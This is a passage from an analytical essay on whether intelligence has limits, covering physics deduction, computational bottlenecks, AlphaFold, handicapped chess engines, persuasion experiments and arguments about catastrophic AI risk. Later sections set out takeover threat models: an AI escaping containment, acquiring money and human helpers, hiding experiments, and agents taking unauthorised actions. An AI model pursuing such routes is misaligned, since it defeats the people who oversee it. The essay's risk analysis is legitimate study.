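and there is no fourth frame to show whether the acceleration stays the same. The frames also don't show what causes it. The ground might pull on everything equally, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation, that masses attract each other, looks worse than either of these, because it needs an unseen object (the Earth) about 10^25 times as massive as anything in the picture. Two apples falling side by side even seem to count against it, since they don't visibly move towards each other.

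Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart do attract each other, but with a force of only about 2.7 × 10^-12 newtons. If nothing else acted on them, each would move about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure is a tenth of that, apparently because of an arithmetic error, but no webcam could detect either distance.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple billions of times harder. To measure such a weak attraction in the 1790s, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure that kept out draughts. The evidence that favoured Einstein over Newton came from long telescope records of Mercury and from photographs of stars near the sun during an eclipse.

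titotal's essay includes pictures of an apple and some grass, and invites readers to work out how a superintelligence could deduce general relativity from them. Both pictures turn out to be computer graphics, made by programs that contain neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's.

The two writers are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be a hypothesis, while titotal asks whether the frames would justify relying on it, since even a monkey with a typewriter could produce the equations. Yudkowsky's weaker claim is more plausible than titotal allows. Titotal offers an accelerating spaceship as a rival explanation, but that is close to the idea that led Einstein to general relativity, that nobody in a small closed box could tell gravity from acceleration. Still, a few webcam frames couldn't confirm the theory. The Earth's pull weakens by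 only about three parts in ten million for each metre of height, so the frames wouldn't even show that gravity depends on distance.

Yudkowsky therefore has a good case that people could infer much more from their evidence than they do. But titotal's examples concern facts that the evidence doesn't contain, and more intelligence wouldn't help anyone infer those.

### From laws to predictions

An AI system that can read the internet can look up physics instead of deducing it from an apple. In a follow-up essay, the same physicist argues that knowing the laws still leaves most of the work undone. The Schrödinger equation governs the electrons in a material, but describing $N$ electrons on a grid with $K$ points in each direction takes about $K^{3N}$ numbers. The smallest unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so with ten points in each direction, describing it would take $10^{84}$ numbers, far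 too many to store.

Physicists therefore use approximations, for example to calculate a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons can't have. The band gap determines things like the colour of an LED. One quick method is often wrong by a factor of two or more. A much better one is still wrong by 7 to 11 percent for some simple materials, and its computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons. If a calculation with 100 electrons takes 100 minutes, one with 10,000 takes about 19,000 years.

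These figures are a good reason to doubt that any mind could design a complicated new machine from equations alone and have it work the first time, but they don't rule out a better approximation. The follow-up essay says that quantum computers might help, and that machine learning might or might not.

Protein folding shows how a shortcut can appear. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape. In principle, physics determines that shape, but decades of physical modelling had only limited success in predicting it. AlphaFold largely avoided simulating the physics. Its 2020 version learned from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had determined, sometimes after years of work on a single protein, and compared each protein with its evolutionary relatives. According to Financial Express' *Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past*, AlphaFold has now mapped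 more than 200 million structures, over a thousand for each one it learned from.

For many purposes, a prediction from AlphaFold now replaces an experiment. But AlphaFold was trained on the results of earlier experiments, and nobody could have built it in 1971, when the public archive of protein structures opened with seven entries. Biologists still test the most important predictions, such as how a drug will bind to its target.

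Some facts leave almost no trace in the available data. The follow-up essay gives the example of an AI that must guess someone's password on the first try after chatting with them for a week. The AI could probably infer the person's age, education and native language. But if it learned that the password was the name of the person's first cat, and that a stranger had named the cat before the person got it, the conversation would contain almost nothing that helped it guess the name. This is because data can't reveal anything about a quantity with which it has no correlation, a limit that Yudkowsky also accepts. The AI would do best to find someone who remembers the cat.

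### Returns to intelligence

An air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots. Economists would say that the marginal return to pilots is low, because something else has run short. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposes asking the same question about intelligence. He lists five things that limit what more of it can achieve:

1. **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments can't start until earlier ones have finished.
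2. **Data.** If nobody has made the necessary measurements, thinking harder may not help.
3. **Intrinsic complexity.** Some systems, including chaotic ones, are too hard for anyone to predict in detail.
4. **Constraints from people.** Laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials slow things down. Amodei notes that a well-behaved AI wouldn't want to break laws or harm people to get round them.
5. **Physical laws.** These limit how fast signals travel and how much computing a machine can do.

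Thorstad's point about bottlenecks can be put as a formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction $p$ of a project's time and becomes $s$ times faster, while everything else stays the same, then

$$\text{speed-up of the whole project} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

| Share of the project that is thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking instant |
|---|---|---|
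| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 2 times faster |
| 80% | 3.6 times faster | 5 times faster |
| 95% | 6.9 times faster | 20 times faster |
| 99% | 9.2 times faster | 100 times faster |

A ten-year project that is 80 percent thinking would still take two years if the thinking took no time. With a mind 10,000 times faster than a person's, it would take less than a day longer than that.

The formula assumes the other work doesn't change, but better thinking can also reduce that work. Suppose the remaining two years are spent on four six-month experiments. If a better scientist could learn as much from two well-chosen experiments, the project would take one year, a tenth of the original time. It would still take at least six months unless someone found a faster kind of experiment or a way to do without experiments.

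Amodei relies on gains of this kind when he predicts that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He imagines AI as a biologist that designs and directs experiments, not just a tool for analysing their results. His best evidence is that some discoveries came long after they became possible. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. For most of that time, a lack of experiments probably wasn't what held them back.

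He also says that he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years of progress in one. These views are consistent, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace, because some delays are fixed. If a cure needs five experiments in a row and each takes a year, the cure will take at least five years, however many scientists there are. But thousands of teams could work in parallel, and their results could all arrive together at the end of that time.

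Amodei has since become bolder. In a video for investors released on 10 November 2026, shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, he predicted that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. In his 2024 essay, he had counted the years only from the arrival of powerful AI, and had said that some rare cancers might persist and that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

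Kalinic reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'* that drug makers were unconvinced. Dave Ricks, chief executive of Eli Lilly, said the prediction would be amazing but was unlikely to come true, partly because human trials take time. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals called such timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried about 50 AI companies on some 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. Another critic pointed out that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years to go from first human test to approval.

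At that pace, a drug that entered human trials today would reach patients in about 2040. Amodei partly answers this in his 2024 essay, arguing that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect a small benefit. Regulators approved the Covid vaccines in about nine months, but those vaccines prevented an infection that was spreading everywhere, so the benefit soon became visible. A drug to prevent Alzheimer's would take much longer to test, even if it worked perfectly, because the disease takes years to develop. Vertex's experience is weaker evidence, because it concerns past AI systems, not the much more capable ones Amodei has in mind.

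### What the atomic bomb cost

Some projects also need materials and labour on a scale that thinking can't supply. Gautam Mukunda, who teaches leadership at Yale, gives the Manhattan Project as an example in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (The Korea Times). The United States gathered some of the world's best physicists at Los Alamos to design the atomic bomb. But the historian Alex Wellerstein calculates that Los Alamos accounted for only 4 percent of the project's cost of almost $2 billion, while the plants that produced uranium and plutonium accounted for 80 percent. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, told Congress in 1945 that there would have been no bomb without scientists, but that scientists alone couldn't have produced one.

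These figures don't separate thinking from everything else, because designing the plants also took a great deal of thought. Better ideas could have made the plants much cheaper. The project investigated centrifuges for enriching uranium but dropped them in favour of other methods, mainly one that forced uranium gas through porous barriers. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as that method. But someone would still have had to mine the uranium and build the centrifuges.

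Mukunda also describes the race to build the first aeroplane. Samuel Langley had $50,000 from the government and an engine four times as powerful as the Wright brothers', but his aircraft fell into the Potomac. The Wrights tested as many as 200 wing shapes in a wind tunnel and designed an aircraft that the pilot could constantly correct. Mukunda concludes that intelligence needs fast, clear feedback, which is available for coding and mathematics but not for curing cancer. That seems right, but the example is also a reason not to rely too much on resources, since the Wrights got their feedback cheaply by thinking of a good way to get it.

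### Intelligence and power

Large projects also depend on other people's cooperation. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Deutsch, once defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Someone then asked him whether, by that definition, Donald Trump must be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that his definition had confused intelligence with power.

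Patel argues that power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. Trump, for example, is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the US government legitimate. Skill at abstract reasoning gives much less power. Physicists, for example, don't run the world. Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine, died in poverty, although having many people like him helped make Britain a world power. Patel therefore expects automated companies to outcompete others in ordinary commercial ways, and doesn't expect one AI to outthink everyone.

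We can answer this objection to the definition by separating an ability from the position in which someone uses it. A president who lost office would keep their abilities but could achieve far less. To compare two minds fairly, we would have to put them in the same positions, as Legg and Hutter's measure does.

Patel's argument shows that great intelligence doesn't automatically bring power, but his readers found gaps in it. One asked whether Trump would achieve his goals more effectively with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Power can depend on intelligence as well as on charisma and ambition. Another reader objected that a single AI is already a collective, because it can copy itself and its copies can share knowledge more easily than people can. If power comes from cooperation, such an AI could get some of that cooperation from its own copies.

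### Chess without a queen

Chess is a rare case in which people have measured how far skill can make up for fewer resources, since a stronger player can start with fewer pieces. An essay on an internet forum used chess to argue that superintelligence isn't omnipotence. It estimated AlphaZero's rating at about 3,500 Elo and the value of each pawn at about 200 points. By those estimates, playing without a queen would lower AlphaZero's rating by about 2,000 points, to 1,500. A grandmaster rated 2,500 should then score about 99.7 percent against it.

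Developers have since trained versions of the chess engine Leela Chess Zero to play people while missing some of its own pieces. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) reports a match in which the engine played without a knight against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) gives results for games it played without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a later challenge in which Leela gave up its queen and its opponents gave up only a knight.

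| Leela's handicap | Opponents | Time for each player | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knight | Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses |
| No rook | grandmasters in the world top 50 | mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| No rook | players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
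| No queen, against no knight | international masters and a grandmaster | about 3 minutes | over 86 percent in the first 300 games |

*I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) cites a survey of fast games on the website Lichess in which Leela starts without its queen. With three minutes each and two extra seconds a move, an opponent needed a Lichess rating of 2,767 to break even when Leela played White, and 2,607 when it played Black. Lichess ratings run higher than official ones, and an estimate on the same forum puts the break-even level with Leela as White at about 2,350 on the official scale.

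The essay was therefore far off for fast games. If ratings work as usual, a grandmaster rated 2,500 should score about 70 percent against a 2,350-strength opponent, not 99.7. However, the essay was about AlphaZero, whose developers hadn't trained it to play without a queen. The essay's main conclusion also seems to hold when people have time to think, since strong players can then win with an extra queen.

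Time also made a large difference in the games without a rook. Leela's performance rating was 2,909 in the fast games but only 2,321 in the slow ones. According to Leela Chess Zero, this gap of about 600 points is larger than the usual gap of about 500 between fast and slow chess.

Leela's success depends on its opponents' mistakes. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler explains that playing the best moves matters much less in these games than keeping up the tension. The engine often has to sacrifice even more material to create chances to win. This wouldn't work against a perfect opponent, and a person who could consult another strong engine would win easily with an extra queen.

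One lesson from chess probably applies outside the game. A much more capable player can overcome a large material disadvantage when its opponents are hurried and make mistakes, but its advantage shrinks when they have more time or better help. Some disadvantages are too large for any player to overcome. For example, a player with only a king can't win, because a lone king can't give checkmate.

Chess differs from the real world in other ways too. People facing an AI system can refuse to play, change the rules or switch the system off. The system can also do things that a chess player can't. A chess player can gain new pieces only by promoting pawns, whereas a business can borrow money, buy equipment and hire staff.

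### Getting round a bottleneck

A capable system that lacks instruments, money or helpers can therefore try to acquire them. The best reply to the arguments above is that an intelligent system wouldn't be restricted to thinking, even though thinking alone isn't enough.

Even the characters in Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* don't succeed by thought alone. At the end of the story, the people persuade the slow beings to give them network access, then read the beings' physics papers and break into their computers. They steal money, send instructions to laboratories and pay an unsuspecting helper to mix some vials. The vials contain the parts of tiny machines, which build better machines. This takes three days for the slow beings and half a billion years for the people, who are therefore about 60 billion times faster.

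Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), makes a similar point without the enormous difference in speed. He imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", equivalent to perhaps 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. They would have no bodies, but they could take control of existing machines, such as self-driving cars, or build robots. They might not need robots, since people already do a lot of work for others they have never met. Patel's point about authority has a similar answer, since owners may willingly hand authority to an AI system that makes them money and gives good advice.

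Resources can also grow quickly. A system that has $1 million and needs $2 billion will have enough in 11 years if it doubles its money every year, and in less than three years if it doubles its money every three months. Amodei allowed in his 2024 essay that such limits can soften over time. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace* thinks he still gave the limits too much weight, and asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or avoid most of them.

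The reply is partly convincing, because a shortage of data or equipment is a poor reason to think that something will never happen. But delay can still matter a great deal. In a follow-up essay, titotal argues that a system working against people's wishes would have to run experiments that take time, sometimes fail and might reveal its plan. If each experiment had a 1 percent chance of exposing the plan, 100 experiments would have a 63 percent chance. The risk of exposure protects people less if the system works openly with its owners' support, because it then has nothing to hide.

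Some questions can also be answered only by waiting. Amodei thinks that AI-assisted biology might double the human lifespan to 150 years, but he concedes that researchers might not know within five to ten years whether they had succeeded. A superintelligence might find reliable early signs that a treatment slows ageing, but it could not confirm directly that people who take the treatment live to 150 until they had done so.

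## Does the case for catastrophic risk need unlimited intelligence?

Some people warn that AI could kill everyone, or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Critics often reply that this fear depends on a machine with impossible powers. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. The superintelligence that people fear would have godlike powers.
2. Nothing can have godlike powers.
3. So the danger is imaginary.

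The limits set by physics, logic and chaos support the second step well. The first step is more doubtful, because a machine might be dangerous without being all-powerful.

### Three critics

In an essay for The Technium, Kevin Kelly calls the expectation of an AI takeover "more akin to a religious belief" because he finds no evidence for the assumptions behind it. His best argument is that every design involves trade-offs. Machines as a group can outrun and outlift any person, but after 200 years of industry no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Kelly likewise expects each artificial mind to exceed us in some ways but not all.

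The neuroscientist Erik Hoel generalizes this in The Intrinsic Perspective's *superintelligence is a free lunch*, an essay first published in July 2017. He asks readers to imagine an organism that is fitter than every other in every environment. It would have to withstand heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Such a creature can be defined but could never exist, and Hoel thinks the same is true of superintelligence. In a later note he concedes that single AI systems now do well at many tasks. He expects AI to match people's general abilities in his lifetime, but still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

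Hoel's analogy supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. No species is the fittest everywhere, but one species can still wipe out others just by being better at hunting them than they are at escaping. The brown tree snake destroyed most of Guam's native forest birds this way after it reached the island in the 1940s or early 1950s.

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, made a more recent version of the case in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026). He argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, like beauty, that self-improvement cannot continue without limit, and that computers have no goals of their own. To support the second claim, he imagines a web browser that takes ten seconds to fetch a page. A programmer cuts this to one second, then to a tenth of a second, but can never make the page arrive before the user asks for it.

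A limit on intelligence is reassuring only if it is close to what people can do. Kaplan is right that his browser can improve only so much, but the third version is already 100 times faster than the first. A reader of Hoel's essay makes the same point about travel. Nothing can go faster than light, but an airliner moving at less than a millionth of that speed is still about 20 times faster than the best sprinter.

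### The no-win game

Hoel's better argument doesn't depend on the word "godlike". In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he imagines a machine 100 times smarter than a person in every field where people solve problems. He says he still wouldn't worry, because intelligence can't make up for a bad enough starting position.

As in chess, any player can lose if the handicap is large enough. In StarCraft, a video game in which players gather resources and build armies, Hoel thinks the best human players would probably beat the machine consistently with a 30-second head start. He then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent faces all of humanity. He compares this to starting StarCraft with a single worker on a map that the opponent's bases already cover, and concludes that no strategy can consistently win.

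One of Hoel's readers objects to the word "consistently". A plan for taking over the world that worked one time in 20 would not work consistently, but would still be a serious danger. Hoel asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather, but control doesn't always require prediction.

Another reader challenges the starting position and expects that people would give AI control voluntarily. A government or company that relies on AI to write its software, manage its supplies and advise its leaders has already given the AI many of the bases on Hoel's map. This is probably the most important gap in his argument. Hoel has good reason to think that a single isolated AI would have little chance against humanity, but companies build AI systems to give them work, and few people plan to isolate the most useful ones.

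### Limits above the human range

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence would be fatal, but they accept much of what these critics say. On the book's website, they agree that intelligence is not a single quantity, that more hardware won't always make an AI smarter, and that greater intelligence may not turn directly into greater power. They also expect AI to hit bottlenecks and plateaus.

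But they see no reason these obstacles should stop AI near the human level. Human intelligence has many limitations too, and people still reached the Moon. Animal intelligence is not a single quantity either, yet people can do far more than chimpanzees. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a strong advantage in one or two abilities might be decisive, and that small advantages can compound extremely quickly.

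Their historical example, the Spanish conquistadors, shows less about intelligence than they suggest. Smallpox killed a large part of the Aztec population, and tens of thousands of local allies fought beside the Spanish at the siege of Tenochtitlan. However, these alliances are also evidence against Hoel's picture of a lone agent facing a united humanity. Hernán Cortés began with only a few hundred soldiers and recruited many of the rest from the Aztecs' enemies.

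How quickly an advantage compounds depends on the rate of growth. Suppose one side starts with 1 percent of the other's resources. If its resources grow by 20 percent a year and the other side's by 10 percent, it will take 53 years to catch up. If its resources instead double every three months, it will take less than two years. Yudkowsky and Soares's "extremely quickly" therefore requires growth far faster than an ordinary economy's.

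An early reply to Kelly and Hoel, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, explains why the limits on human brains might not apply to machines. Evolution shaped our brains to help us survive and reproduce on little energy, and a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal. An engineer can ignore these requirements. The essay also notes that people who are good at one kind of thinking tend to be good at others, which we would not expect if improving at one usually meant getting worse at the rest.

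The essay accepts that no intelligence can be infinite or solve every problem. It argues that a machine doesn't need unlimited intelligence to be a threat, because it only has to overcome human-level defences. There might be a fairly short list of problems that are trivial for the machine and impossible for us, and that could be enough.

This answers the claim that nothing short of a god could be dangerous. It does less to answer Hoel's later argument, because Hoel considers obtaining materials the hard part, and the essay assumes that the AI gets them through "some unspecified general villainy".

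### The argument in six premises

The disagreement is easier to follow with the argument for catastrophic risk written out as premises. Authors put it in different ways, but a typical version looks like this:

| Premise | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1. Companies will build AI systems that pursue goals over long periods. | No particular level of intelligence beyond competence |
| 2. Some of these systems will act on goals that conflict with what people want, and developers won't correct them in time. | No particular level, unless the system has to outwit its developers |
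| 3. For most goals, it helps to gain resources and avoid being switched off. | No particular level beyond the ability to plan |
| 4. Such a system can get past the people who try to contain it. | Superiority over human defenders |
| 5. It can then gain so much power that people can't take back control. | Superiority over human defenders for as long as this takes |
| 6. It can do all this within days, before anyone can respond. | Extreme powers, such as rapid molecular manufacturing |

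**None of the six requires intelligence to be unlimited.** Even the last requires only very high ability and a world that allows such shortcuts. Molecular manufacturing uses tiny machines to build things, including more tiny machines, out of individual molecules. Living cells do something similar, so physics doesn't rule it out in general. It is doubtful whether any mind could design such machines and make them work without a long series of experiments.

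*Why They Disagree* (2025) sets out Yudkowsky's own argument in a similar way. In that version, security systems have human and technical weaknesses that a "sufficiently intelligent" AI could exploit. Once on less closely controlled computers, it can improve itself unobserved until it is "smart enough to kill everyone". Both phrases refer to a finite level of intelligence, but neither indicates how high that level is. If "sufficiently intelligent" just means intelligent enough to succeed, the premise is true by definition and is no evidence about whether AI will reach that level.

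Kaplan's objection about goals challenges the second premise. AI agents took unauthorised actions against outside organisations in 2026, although none was a superintelligence. Persuasion published Kaplan's article the day after one such case became widely known. He sees the case as support for his view because the AI finished its assigned task and reported the results. He may be right that it had no goals of its own, but an AI can satisfy the second premise by pursuing an assigned goal in a way that people would have forbidden.

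### Without the extreme powers

Dropping the sixth premise weakens the conclusion considerably. With rapid molecular manufacturing, an AI might need very little help from people, and its first serious attempt could end human history. Without it, the AI would have to rely on existing factories, weapons and institutions. It would need money and helpers, and might need years. People would have time to notice and could learn from failed attempts.

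Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hostile AI with superhuman abilities would succeed 90 percent of the time if rapid molecular manufacturing were possible, and 30 percent of the time if it weren't. Someone who thought the technology had an even chance of being possible would put the AI's overall chance of success at 60 percent. Learning that the technology was impossible would lower this estimate to 30 percent. To bring the estimate close to zero, a critic would also have to show that the slower routes fail.

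The remaining argument is that catastrophe is possible, and perhaps likely if people are careless. This is a weaker claim than the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but it contradicts the critics' conclusion that the danger is imaginary.

Other routes to catastrophe require even less intelligence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats "Superintelligence Is Required" as an objection to answer. It considers permanent loss of power as well as extinction. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls biological weapons the most concrete catastrophic risk, because people could misuse an AI that had no plans of its own. Kaplan also accepts that people could use AI to design deadly viruses.

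### A measured advantage in persuasion

If the argument requires only that an AI outperform human defenders, evidence about abilities just above the human range matters. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* lists several human feats, including that of Chris Voss, an FBI negotiator who used only a telephone to persuade two armed bank robbers to surrender. The essay argues that an AI might turn someone from hostile to cooperative in the same way.

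A commenter replies that robbers surrounded by American police often have good reason to give up, since the police won't let them trade hostages for an escape. Voss may have persuaded them to do what was best for them anyway. The commenter adds that we would hear stories like this even if there were a firm limit on how persuasive anyone can be.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues provide better evidence in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a preprint reporting four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

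| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Average shift compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them later practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place. This brought their average shift to 9.7 points, but the AI's was still 4.1 points higher.

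In the fourth experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more on average, and people who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for seven years.

The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This restriction also reduced the number of factual claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. People tended to change their minds more in conversations with more claims, whether or not the claims were accurate.

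Yudkowsky and Soares describe this kind of limited superiority, which requires no mysterious insight into the human mind. But when an advantage has a known cause, defenders can try to remove it. For example, a company could limit how much an AI may write to the people who guard it.

The effects also faded among participants who answered again five to ten months later. The AI's average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that all the conversations were written and between strangers. Human persuaders might do better face to face, or with someone who already trusted them.

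Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that AI would meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest". *AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the claim about persuasion, citing reports that link chatbots to suicides and a study in which GPT-4 did better than people in debates. The participants in the debates had nothing at stake. The suicides are much more serious, but they don't show how AI compares with trained human persuaders.

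The new experiments don't settle the matter either, because people lose nothing by changing an opinion and many willingly give £1 to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this objection to an earlier test, in which participants could give up a £20 bonus. Their prediction could still be right, though it looks less certain after these results.

An AI that secretly asks people for help risks exposure, as it would if it experimented in secret. Suppose it approaches people one at a time, and each person has a 1 percent chance of agreeing to help and a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that someone agrees before anyone reports it is only one in six. But a takeover might not require anyone to act against what they see as their own interests if owners willingly hand over authority.

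### How much is enough, and who else has it

Nobody knows how large an advantage an AI would need. Hoel thinks that being 100 times smarter would not be enough, while Yudkowsky and Soares think that strong superiority in one or two abilities might be. They disagree partly because they are imagining different situations. An AI that starts with nothing needs a much larger advantage than one that already runs power stations, writes software for banks and has the trust of the people in charge. Experiments like those on persuasion measure one ability at a time, so they can't show how several abilities would combine in a long struggle in which both sides adapt.

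The size of the advantage also depends on the defenders' own AI systems. Kaplan's answer to malevolent AI is "benevolent AI". If one AI can design a virus, he argues, another can design a vaccine, and a system that finds security flaws can probably help fix them. Understanding AI has similarly predicted a competitive economy with many AI systems, not a single one that takes over the world. If the defenders' systems are about as capable as the attacker's, an AI could be far more intelligent than any person and still have no decisive advantage.

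But equal ability doesn't guarantee equal results. A virus spreads by itself, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and delivered to billions of people. If defenders fix 99.9 percent of 10,000 security flaws, an attacker still has ten to choose from. However, defenders can inspect their own systems before an attacker does, and they usually have far more resources. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), some analysts fear that AI will favour attackers, for instance by helping them invent biological weapons, but others are less worried.

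The defenders' AI systems also have to be trustworthy. If developers build them with the same methods used to build the attacking AI, they may share its faults, and several systems that fail in the same way offer little more protection than one.

Comparable systems may not exist at the critical time, either. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* considers an intelligence explosion that gives one country a decisive lead. Countries have sometimes started wars to stop a rival from gaining such a lead. The paper gives reasons to doubt that they would do so over AI, but argues that they might risk nuclear war if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves very fast. This would only require governments to believe, even wrongly, that the rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.
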